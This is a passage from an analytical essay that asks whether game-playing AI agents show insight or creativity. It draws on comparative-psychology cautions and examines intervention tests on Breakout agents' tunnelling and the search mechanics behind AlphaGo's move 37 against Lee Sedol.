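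Deep Blue probably did make a random move, and Kasparov may have misread it, but nobody has shown that it cost him the match. Campbell and Greengard do agree that he overestimated Deep Blue when he resigned the second game. The claim that one bug explains his defeat is a good example of the speculation Lipton and Steinhardt criticize.

### Morgan's canon and Betty the crow

Psychologists who study animals have dealt with this problem for more than a century. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans amazed audiences by appearing to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed. Pfungst found that the horse had been responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) treats the case as a reminder to rule out other explanations.

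The standard rule, Morgan's canon, is older than the Hans affair. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if one lower on the scale of evolution and development explains it fairly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan's Canon* reproduces his drawing of his dog, which lifted a gate latch with its head by accident and eventually learned to open the gate that way. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches. A researcher with records of an agent's training can similarly check how the agent learned its solution.

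Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, cites half a dozen critiques of the canon but notes that it remains influential in the field. The canon is particularly hard to apply to programs, because they have no place on an evolutionary scale. A search through millions of positions could count as higher than a habit stored in a network's weights, because it looks ahead, or as lower, because it is mechanical. Even if researchers agreed on a ranking, the simpler explanation would only be the one to test first.

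The crow Betty shows how hard it is to test such explanations properly. Halina (2021) reports in *Insightful artificial intelligence* that psychologists in this area define insight as the sudden appearance of a complete solution without trial and error. They usually trace it to the animal's ability to simulate actions before carrying them out and to reason about general properties such as rigidity, whatever an object's usual purpose. Halina later applies the same standards to AlphaGo.

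In a 2002 study at the University of Oxford, a crow named Betty was supposed to choose between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Another crow flew off with the hooked wire, so Betty bent the straight one into a hook and used it to lift the bucket.

It looked like insight because the usual alternative explanations didn't seem to apply. Betty had never handled wire and had very little experience with anything similar, so she could hardly have learned the trick by trial and error. After follow-up tests, the researchers also thought she was unlikely to be following an inherited routine. One of them, Alex Kacelnik, suggested that she might understand hooks at a level unknown outside humans.

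Betty sometimes modified a tool and then tried to lift the food with the unmodified end, which is odd if she understood what a hook is for. In 2016, researchers reported that New Caledonian crows, Betty's species, naturally make hooked tools. A 2018 study found that these crows get at food faster with hooked tools than with straight ones, regardless of the material, the type of food or the setting. Evolution could therefore have favoured a tendency to make hooks. Halina leaves open whether that tendency is a fixed routine or something more flexible, so the case for insight is weaker but not refuted.

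In 2002, researchers judged it unlikely that Betty's performance was an inherited routine, partly because they did not know enough about what her species does in the wild. The performance was reassessed in 2016 because people had learned more about the species. Ruling out a simpler explanation for an agent's behaviour likewise depends on how much people know about its training and environment.

### The opposite error

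Caution has also led to mistakes. For decades many psychologists refused to explain animal behaviour by beliefs or intentions, but later researchers found complex cognition in apes, then in crows and parrots, and recently in octopuses and honey bees. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* draws a lesson from this history for judging AI.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls the biased tendency to judge animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". For instance, some psychologists compared children on a familiar carer's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers through a plastic screen, and attributed the difference in results to species.

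Critics of RL often complain that agents exploit flaws in the reward instead of learning the task. Buckner replies that people do this too. In the video game *Fallout 4*, players earn a few experience points each time they build something, and some spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues tens of thousands of times. The designers respond by patching the game, and nobody concludes that these players cannot understand games.

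People's explanations of their own behaviour are also less reliable than they seem. Buckner describes experiments on choice blindness in which people choose between options and the experimenter then secretly hands them one they did not choose. Most then explain why they chose it. People seem to like such explanations from machines as well. Researchers trained a system to attach human players' explanations to the moves of a program playing *Frogger*. Users preferred these explanations to the program's actual confidence values, although the explanations had no causal link to its decisions.

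This is a fair reply to critics who expect machines to do what people cannot, but it doesn't address whether neural networks can transfer what they learn to very different tasks. Buckner leaves that aside as an open empirical question, so Mitchell's check still applies. Her check doesn't hold machines to a higher standard than ordinary people, who use what they know in new settings all the time.

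*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways to judge a machine unfairly. One is to treat every failure as a lack of ability when something else may have caused it. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

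Some disputes of this kind are harder to resolve. Language models could solve puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly when they couldn't run code. Both explanations predict worse performance on the shuffled puzzles, so we can't tell from that result alone which is right.

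The second kind of unfairness is to dismiss a method because it is not the human one. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a program that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot add, because it fails on any sum outside the table. A program with a general method for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way. By this standard, an agent's use of numerical estimates is not in itself a reason to deny it insight, and the judgement should depend on how wide a range of problems its method can handle.

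Much human creativity would look doubtful under the same suspicion. A composer has had teachers, has heard thousands of pieces, and may have found the best passage while playing idly at the piano. The composer's account of how it came about may be sincere but wrong. In *Machine creativity*, the chess writer Silver (2016) adds that someone who breaks a rule out of ignorance isn't being creative, because a creative person must know the old ideas and realise that the new one departs from them. This condition would exclude still more people, such as a self-taught mathematician who proves a theorem without knowing whether anyone has proved it before.

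Few human works would count as creative if a teacher's influence or a lucky accident were enough to disqualify them. People still call a composer creative because of other evidence, such as revisions, later pieces and the ability to work to a new commission. Agents should be able to qualify as creative on the same kind of evidence. Using the same standard for both does not imply that composers work the way agents do. Capraro (2026) warns in *LLMorphism* against concluding from similar output that people think like language models.

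### Rival explanations and their tests

A simpler explanation is worth testing if it and insight predict different behaviour from the agent in some situation. An intervention test creates that situation and compares the predictions with what the agent does. Seven simpler explanations come up repeatedly.

| Simpler explanation | Experiment | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Retrain with new random seeds | Many runs find the solution |
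| Exhaustive search | Give a plain search the same budget | The plain search fails |
| Fixed habit | Change the situation | The agent adapts its solution |
| Imitation | Search the training data | No close precedent turns up |
| Flaw in the environment | Repair the flaw and retrain | The solution still works |
| Designers' contribution | Remove it and retrain | The agent still finds the solution |
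| Observers' ignorance | Ask stronger judges later | They still find it good and far from obvious |

Retraining an agent with different random seeds can test whether it found a solution by luck. A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, including the agent's starting weights. Replaying the trained agent does not test this, because it will repeat what it learned even if it first found the solution by luck. A few new training runs are weak evidence. If training finds the solution in a quarter of runs on average, ten new runs will all miss it about 6% of the time. If every run finds it, luck is a poor explanation, but the reward may lead almost any learner to that solution. The nearest human equivalent is independent discovery. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, which makes luck unlikely but also suggests that the mathematics of their day had brought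 it within reach.

Chance can be ruled out as an explanation for the grid agent's shortcut in the earlier example, but plain search can't. The agent, which seldom explored, needed about 64,000 tries to find the shortcut. A program that chose every move at random, without learning, would make the three necessary moves once in 4³ = 64 tries on average, a thousand times sooner. If the only route took thirty exact moves, the random program would need about 4³⁰ tries, or a billion billion, so plain search could not explain an agent that found it. The count of tries has to include training, because an agent that answers at once after a hundred million practice games has already done a lot of searching.

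An experimenter could test the same agent for a fixed habit by moving the gap two squares along the wall. If the agent has only memorised a series of moves, it will walk into the wall where the gap used to be. But it might also fail because the picture looks unfamiliar, which is the ambiguity Millière and Rathkopf describe. The experimenter therefore needs a second change, such as repainting the walls, that alters the picture just as much but leaves the old route open. If the agent still gets through the repainted wall but fails when the gap moves, habit is the better explanation. Researchers have run similar experiments to test the claim that an agent discovered tunnelling in the video game *Breakout*.

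Checking for imitation is easy when an agent learned only from self-play, because there are no human examples to find. It is much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, since the source may be a translation or rewording that shares no phrase with the output. Where practical, researchers can get a clearer answer by removing the suspected examples and retraining the model.

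Repairing a flaw shows whether a solution depended on it. Closing the gap in the wall would end the grid agent's shortcut, but it would not show that finding the gap took no skill. Similarly, a patch to *Fallout 4* does not show that its players were stupid. If the bug is in the agent itself, the repair has to be made to the agent's code. If Campbell is right, a corrected Deep Blue, given the same position again, should play the move that prolonged the game.

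Ablation means removing the designers' contributions one at a time. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that many papers introduce several changes at once without ablation, so readers cannot tell which one mattered. In one case they cite, improvements credited to new network designs actually came from better tuning of the training settings. They add that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. For TD-Gammon, the useful experiment would be to train the network without Tesauro's hand-made features and see whether it still rated splitting above the alternatives. The experiment could not remove everything he supplied, because the network cannot be trained without a reward.

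Stronger judges can confirm or overturn a verdict. Evaluations by later backgammon programs did both for TD-Gammon's split. Judges should rate the solution alongside ordinary ones, without knowing which came from a machine. They should include a historian of the game, since even the strongest player may not know that a surprising move is an old one.

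## The tunnel in Breakout

Researchers have run the test for a fixed habit on agents that play *Breakout*, which Atari released in arcades in 1976 and for its home console in 1978. The player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points, and a player who misses the ball loses a turn. If the player clears a channel through the wall, the ball can pass through and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the bricks. While it is up there, it knocks out many bricks in quick succession and the player cannot miss it.

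In February 2015 DeepMind published an agent called the deep Q-network, or DQN, that played this way. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, explain that DQN received only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. With the same design and training settings for every game, it beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games, and in more than half of the 49 it reached over 75% of a professional human player's level. Kumaran and Hassabis also credit DQN with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Their example is *Breakout*, where the agent first dug a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

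The trick was nearly forty years old by then, though nobody had told DQN about it. In the manual for the arcade machine, Atari calls it a "breakout" and explains that it earns a large number of points. The machine halves the width of the paddle when a player breaks through, and speeds up the ball once it hits the high-value bricks at the back. The game's designers evidently expected good players to break through, and made the game harder for those who did.

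### Why a tunnel pays

For each possible action, DQN's network puts out a number Q(s, a). This is its estimate of the discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes action a in situation s and then keeps choosing the actions it rates best. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. As in the earlier grid example, a breakthrough gradually raises the estimates for the situations that led up to it. The agent also stores its experiences and trains on samples of them, so one lucky breakthrough can contribute to many corrections.

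Bricks at the back are worth more than those at the front (7 points against 1 in the arcade version), but this cannot be what drew DQN to them. As Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, explain, the algorithm cuts every reward to between −1 and 1, so all bricks counted the same. The tunnel's advantages for DQN were speed and safety. Suppose the ball hits a brick every 40 steps when it has to return to the paddle each time, and every 5 steps when it is above the wall. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the next ten bricks are worth:

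- from below: 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁸⁰ + … + 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.0
- from above: 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + … + 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7

Without discounting, the tunnel's only advantage would be the lower risk of losing the ball.

Digging the tunnel requires less planning than "far-sighted" suggests. The agent loses no points by digging, because each brick in the channel scores as much as any other. The grid agent, by contrast, had to make several unrewarded moves before its shortcut earned a reward. An agent that only keeps the ball in play in *Breakout* will eventually open a gap, and training can then reinforce whatever led to it.

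### Signs of a strategy

Zahavy and colleagues trained a DQN agent and recorded the activity of its network in 120,000 game situations. They drew a map that places situations close together if the network processes them similarly. In three neighbouring clusters on this map, the agent was digging at the left side of the wall. Once it entered these clusters, it did not leave them until it had finished the tunnel. Its estimate of future reward rose as it cleared bricks from the tunnel and peaked when it removed the last one.

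One small cluster of situations came from a bug in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. The bug sometimes lets the ball through a tunnel that still has bricks in it. The network gave these situations high estimates too, so its estimates depended on what usually happened next, not just on whether the picture showed an open tunnel.

Zahavy and colleagues also found that the agent often got stuck when few bricks were left, with the ball repeating a path that hit nothing. They reported that the best agents of the time scored about 450 of a possible 896 points, roughly one of the two walls. The second wall looks exactly like the first except for the score on the screen, and they suspected that the network relied on the score digits. A score of 450 is hard to reconcile with Kumaran and Hassabis's earlier statement that DQN's strategies, such as the tunnel, let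 it reach the maximum attainable score.

A second line of evidence comes from saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made them by blurring a small patch of the screen, running the network again and measuring how much its output changed. The saliency of the patch centred on point (i, j) is

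S(i, j) = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blurred patch, and π stands for the numbers from which the network computes its action probabilities. They repeated this across the screen, and did the same for the network's estimate of future reward. If blurring the ball changes the output a lot, the ball lights up on the map.

The researchers expected promising places for a tunnel to be salient from early in the game. Instead, their agent seemed to switch into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. In one example, the agent's reward estimate at first hardly depended on the bricks. Twenty frames later, it had begun to depend on the far left of the wall and continued to do so for the next 70 frames.

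Greydanus and colleagues concluded that their agent for *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, had learned a precise series of actions that worked against its one predictable opponent. The agent seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shoot at the top, but the saliency map showed that its output depended on little besides its own paddle while it set up the shot.

The *Breakout* evidence fits an agent that detects an unfinished tunnel and aims at it. It fits equally well with an agent that usually sends the ball left and whose reward estimate rises because a hole there has always led to points. In normal play the two agents would look the same, since the wall always starts complete and the tunnel always appears where the agent tends to shoot.

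### One brick short

To separate these explanations, researchers needed to change the wall mid-game, which is hard to do with the original program. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore rewrote *Breakout* for *TOYBOX* so that they could pause the game at any point, edit the bricks, ball or paddle, and let the agent continue.

They trained two agents in this version with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points per game, and the other trained for 50 million and averaged 777, so both played well. For the tunnel test, they chose a brick, removed all the others in its column and counted how many steps the agent took to hit the remaining brick. They ran 30 trials for each brick in the wall. The agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

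Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that their agents had learned to exploit tunnels in general. Each agent was instead good at making one particular tunnel. An agent that could exploit any tunnel should have finished each one quickly, wherever it was, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one with more training to the centre column, regardless of where the nearly finished tunnel was.

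Another test in the same paper makes it less likely that the agents failed only because the edited walls looked strange. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at angles that the agents may never have met in training, and both agents coped surprisingly well. At every angle except the horizontal, where the ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle, the agent with more training cleared the whole wall in at least one of its 30 trials. After vertical launches, it sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down from the centre of the paddle without making progress. So the agents could handle some new situations, and what they had learned about returning the ball was more general than what they had learned about tunnels. This control is imperfect, though, because an unfamiliar angle changes the picture less than an edited wall does.

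*TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), a longer paper on the same software, reports the tunnel test for an agent trained with PPO for 50 million steps. The agent cleared the centre column very quickly, the column to the left of it and some bricks in the upper left more slowly, and the rest at about the same slow pace. The settings, the range of times and the favoured column all match the 2018 results, so this should not count as an independent replication. A better replication would repeat the test on many agents trained from different random seeds. Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms to compare scores. The seed could matter a great deal, as one of the ten *Breakout* agents trained with an algorithm called ACKTR never reached an average of 2 points.

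### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used the same software to test the saliency maps. They took a frame in which the area around a tunnel was highly salient for an agent trained with A2C, another common algorithm. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the salient area should move with the tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways by various distances, mirrored the bricks, and then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

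The saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. The bright area faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right, rather than simply following the tunnel. Since the paddle was on the right in the original frame, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still differed from the original. Even a complete mirror image, in which the tunnel, ball and paddle kept their relative positions, did not produce a mirrored saliency map.

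This experiment measured how sensitive the network was to parts of the picture, not where the agent sent the ball, and an agent's behavior can change while saliency stays nearly the same. Atrey and colleagues showed this with *Amidar*, a maze game in which the displayed score was often highly salient. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the agent did worse, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The *Breakout* maps are therefore good evidence against using saliency to prove that an agent aims at tunnels. The evidence that agents do not aim at them comes mainly from the one-brick test.

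Few researchers had checked such interpretations. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them contained a total of 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three of the claims. One of the claims that Atrey and colleagues considered untestable comes from Zahavy and colleagues, who wrote that an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest* had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Nobody has said how the agent's behaviour would have differed if it had shot the diver without mistaking it for an enemy.

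### A habit can still be a strategy

None of the intervention tests used DQN. The tunnel tests used PPO, and the saliency test used A2C. Zahavy and colleagues studied a DQN agent but only observed it playing. The 2015 agent might have passed the one-brick test, but its different algorithm is little reason to expect this. It too trained on a wall that always started complete, so it had just as little need to learn about tunnels in other places.

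Agents dug the tunnel in different places. Those that Zahavy and Greydanus studied dug on the left, and those that Foley tested shot to the right or the centre. The location seems to depend on accidents of training. But agents trained with several algorithms ended up making a tunnel, which suggests that the reward leads most competent learners to make one regardless of those accidents.

A habit of digging in one place can also be a sensible strategy. The game never requires a second kind of tunnel, and a person who always dug on the left would be playing well. Training also strengthened the habit because it worked, so it differs from a tic that happens to be useful. But a person who understood why the tunnel works would switch sides if they found a nearly finished one on the right. The tested agents did not switch, so they had learned to dig a working tunnel without learning the general idea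 behind it.

### Easier games

More recent experiments suggest that this narrowness is common. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the original Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. In one version of *Pong*, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should not make the game harder, and PPO agents trained on this version won by an average of 18.1 points. Agents trained on the normal game won it by an average of 16.0 points but lost the altered version by 12.6. They had apparently been using the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, to work out where the ball was.

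The human players in that study lost both versions of *Pong*, by 13.7 and 12.2 points, so they had little skill to lose, and the agents' collapse brought them down to about the human level. Some of the other drops are ambiguous. In *Kangaroo*, the agents' score fell from 1,838 to 0 when Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemies, but agents that trained without enemies also scored 0. They had probably never found the remaining rewards, which would be a failure of exploration rather than adaptation.

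Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, compared agents with people on a larger scale. They recruited about 130 people online and assigned each to one of 15 games. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 and then an altered version, usually a simpler one, for another 15. Their scores rose sharply in 11 games and clearly in two more, but fell slightly in *Bank Heist* and further in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze was new.

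The agents mostly got worse. Even IMPALA, which did best among the algorithms that work directly from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels generally did better, and one type built on decision trees lost less than 30% in 9 games. But the agents given object lists also struggled with most changes to the gameplay.

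Part of this gap may come from the design of the study. The participants always played the altered version last, so they had more practice by then, while the agents had stopped learning. People also have a lifetime of experience with moving objects, whereas the agents had seen only one version of one game. IMPALA still scored above expert human level on average across a larger set of altered games, because it had started so far ahead. Blüml and colleagues nonetheless have good evidence that a high score is a poor guide to whether an agent can adapt, even to a change that makes the game easier. None of these examples involves a tunnel, but they make the results with *Breakout* look typical.

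### The six questions

The tunnel was new to DQN, which had no human games to copy, but players had used it since the 1970s. DeepMind's researchers were surprised that a program starting from pixels would find it, though Atari's manual had already described the tunnel itself. The tunnel was clearly valuable as measured by the score, which was also the agent's reward, but it did not get the agents of the time far into the second wall.

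DQN found the tunnel by trial and error, earning points for every brick along the way, so we can explain the discovery without pure luck or sophisticated planning. The agent did evaluate its own progress, and the rising value estimates that Zahavy and colleagues recorded are the best evidence that it was creative. There is no such evidence of flexibility, because DQN has not been tested for it and the PPO agents that were tested failed.

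In Boden's terms, the tunnel is at most a modest case of exploratory creativity, since it was new to the agent but well within the rules of the game. The 2015 result supports the claim that an agent can find a good solution that nobody gave it. The stronger claim, that the agent discovered tunnelling as a strategy it could use elsewhere, would require evidence that a DQN agent finishes a tunnel on whichever side the experimenter starts one.

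## Move 37: AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016

Atari's manual described the *Breakout* tunnel, so an experienced player could have told DQN's designers to expect it. No Go expert predicted move 37, the best-known move by AlphaGo, a later DeepMind program. AlphaGo played it in the second game of a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won four of the games.

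### Why the move looked wrong

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. Players therefore think in terms of lines, counted inwards from the edge. A row of stones on the third line encloses the two lines of points between it and the edge, while a row on the fourth encloses three but is easier to invade. Halina quotes a common proverb, "high move for influence, low move for territory", where high means the fourth line and low the third. Influence is the help that stones facing the centre give in later fights.

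To make a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent usually gains some territory along the edge, while the player builds a wall facing the centre. The usual target is a stone on the third line, so the opponent gets two lines of territory. Lee had just put a stone on the fourth line, on the right side of the board, so AlphaGo's shoulder hit was on the fifth line and offered him three lines instead of two. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that the move seemed to hand over the territory it should have limited.

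Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought someone had relayed the move wrongly. He later called it "creative" and "unique". Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. He had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative". Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version in October 2015, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the move goes against all conventional teaching. An Younggil, another professional, found the shoulder hit rare and intriguing, but he called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame.

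All four understood the position far better than most people, but they could not tell from the board how the program had arrived at the move. Fan Hui later analysed the games for DeepMind with two other professionals and wrote that AlphaGo was "unconstrained by human biases" (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*). That description is at best half true of the version that beat Lee.

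### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a look-ahead search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee followed the same general plan, but DeepMind trained it for some months longer.

The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human moves in about 28 million positions from games by strong players on an internet Go server. In positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Then a copy of the network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

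The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on human games, it memorised their results, so the researchers generated 30 million games of self-play. In each game, the imitation network played the first part, the computer then picked one legal move at random, and the network trained by reinforcement finished the game for both sides. The researchers added only the position right after the random move to the training set. The value network therefore learned from millions of positions that a sensible player would probably never have reached, which may have helped it to rate moves that people don't usually play.

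The third component, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates continuations. In each simulation the program works its way down a tree of possible moves, and at every position it follows the move a with the highest total:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest is a bonus for exploration. P(a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the number for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The bonus grows with the prior and shrinks each time the search tries the move. DeepMind set c to 5, which, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), favours a lot of exploration compared with earlier Go programs.

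When a simulation reaches the end of the tree, AlphaGo averages two evaluations of the position. One is the value network's estimate, and the other is the outcome of a quick game that a cruder policy, also trained to imitate people, plays to the finish. The average then updates Q for every move along the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average, which may depend on a few lucky results.

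AlphaGo looked first at moves human players were likely to make, because its priors came from the imitation network, even though the copy trained by reinforcement was the stronger player. AlphaGo did better this way. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is probably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

### How a neglected move gets its turn

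Suppose AlphaGo has run 10,000 simulations in an even position. Its favourite move has a prior of 0.5, and 8,000 simulations have given it an average of 0.01. An unusual move has a prior of 0.0001 and no simulations yet, so its average counts as 0. Their totals are:

- favourite: 0.01 + 5 × 0.5 × 100 ÷ 8,001 ≈ 0.041
- unusual move: 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 100 ÷ 1 = 0.05

If no other move scores higher, the next simulation tries the unusual one. The square root in the formula makes this possible, because without it the untried move's bonus would stay at 0.0005 however long the search ran.

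What the search does next depends heavily on the first result. If it is 0.2, the move's new total is 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225, and the search returns to it at once. If it is −0.3, the search will not try the move again until it has run about 1.5 million simulations. Even after a good start, the move needs more than 8,000 simulations of its own to overtake the favourite, so AlphaGo will not play it because of one lucky result.

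The better the favourite is, the more simulations AlphaGo runs before it first tries the unusual move. If the favourite averages 0.2, that takes roughly 170,000 simulations. AlphaGo could run that many because each processor thread could play out about a thousand games a second from an empty board, and the version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors. It could not have searched every possible game, since Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which makes around 10³⁶⁰ games.

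Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the high estimate for move 37 must have come from the value network, which was trained on self-play games, because the quick playouts imitate people. This is likely but not certain, since playouts in a human style could also favour the stone once it was on the board. Silver and colleagues published separate evaluations by the value network and the playouts for one of AlphaGo's moves against Fan Hui, and the same breakdown for move 37 would settle the question.

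### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Just after the match, DeepMind said on Google's blog that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. Fan Hui gives the same figure and attributes it to AlphaGo's calculations. This estimate measures how surprising the move was to people.

The figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not of how good the move was. DeepMind trained the network to predict human moves, and the search then evaluated them. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, AlphaGo rated the move as good, but as one that "would never be played by a human player". *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes a prior as the probability that an action is the best one, but applying that definition here would wrongly imply that AlphaGo played a move it rated as almost certainly inferior.

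A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 carries 13.3 bits of surprise for an observer whose expectations match the network's predictions. Lee's and Redmond's expectations would have differed somewhat, because the network had learned from strong players on a server, not world champions. Nobody has checked the estimate. A researcher would have to show the position to thousands of players to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

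A low prior probability is also common, because a few good candidates take most of the probability in any position, leaving very little for the other 200 or more legal moves. In the Google Arts & Culture piece, Demis Hassabis similarly says that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but that a creative move must also be effective.

Strict novelty is easy to achieve in Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that 99% of opening sequences in professional games have no precedent by move 21. By move 37, nearly every player faces a position that nobody has seen before. If move 37 was new in an interesting sense, it was because experts had ruled out that kind of move in that kind of position.

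### Lee's move 78

In the fourth game, after he had already lost the match, Lee played move 78, which became known as "God's Touch". AlphaGo replied badly and later resigned. DeepMind gave move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as move 37.

The low prior may also help explain why Lee's move worked. AlphaGo used the same human-trained network to decide which of his possible moves to examine, so its search had probably spent very little time on this one.

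Moves 37 and 78 were equally surprising by DeepMind's measure, but move 37 was sound against any opponent, while move 78 won the game because of a weakness in AlphaGo. According to Go Magic, analysis with modern programs shows that move 78 should not have worked. AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it and lost its lead through its own replies.

Calling only AlphaGo's move creative because it was sound excludes Lee's, one of the most admired moves in human Go. Anyone who instead calls only Lee's move creative, because it turned the game, has to accept that a move's creativity depends on the opponent making a mistake. The remaining option is to judge how the move was produced, for instance by whether Lee understood what he was attempting and wanted to win. That is consistent, but it relies on what we know about Lee, not on how surprising his move was. By the same standard, the public's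 astonishment at move 37 is not evidence for or against AlphaGo's creativity.

### The verdict of stronger programs

KataGo is a free Go program that plays much better than the AlphaGo of 2016. Its main developer, David Wu, says that a recent version of its network gives move 37 a prior of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure and amounts to only 2 bits of surprise. KataGo's network learned from a huge number of games against itself, while AlphaGo's priors came from human games. Move 37 was therefore surprising in 2016 more because it went against human players' habits than because it was very hard to find.

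Wu adds that KataGo's evaluation barely changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves that were about as good. A KataGo analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) is slightly more favourable, since KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. The two verdicts are compatible if move 37 was one of several good moves and different versions of KataGo choose a slightly different order.

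DeepMind's account of the game, in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), calls move 37 decisive because the stone turned out to be perfectly placed for AlphaGo's win about a hundred moves later. AlphaGo's steady evaluation of its position neither supports this claim nor counts against it, since even a perfect move cannot improve a position that the program has already judged correctly. A better argument against the claim is that AlphaGo may have had equally good alternatives. If so, move 37 did not decide the game, however useful the stone later became.

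KataGo's evaluations are not fully independent, because its methods descend from AlphaGo's and it could share some of AlphaGo's errors, much as TD-Gammon's rollouts shared the program's weakness in back games. But KataGo is very strong. Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed in 2026, believes it is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play.

Wu thinks brute-force search would never find a move like this, because the move leads to no sharp tactics that calculation could resolve. The choice depends on whether the resulting shapes will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he doubts that anyone could explain it properly in words. Morse says something similar about a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone advantage at the start. Morse thought Shin was better at reading out sequences and KataGo was far better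 at judging positions. On this evidence, people are wrong to dismiss move 37 as the product of raw calculation. Search led AlphaGo to consider a move that it would hardly have considered through imitation alone, and its learned judgement of positions probably led it to choose that move.

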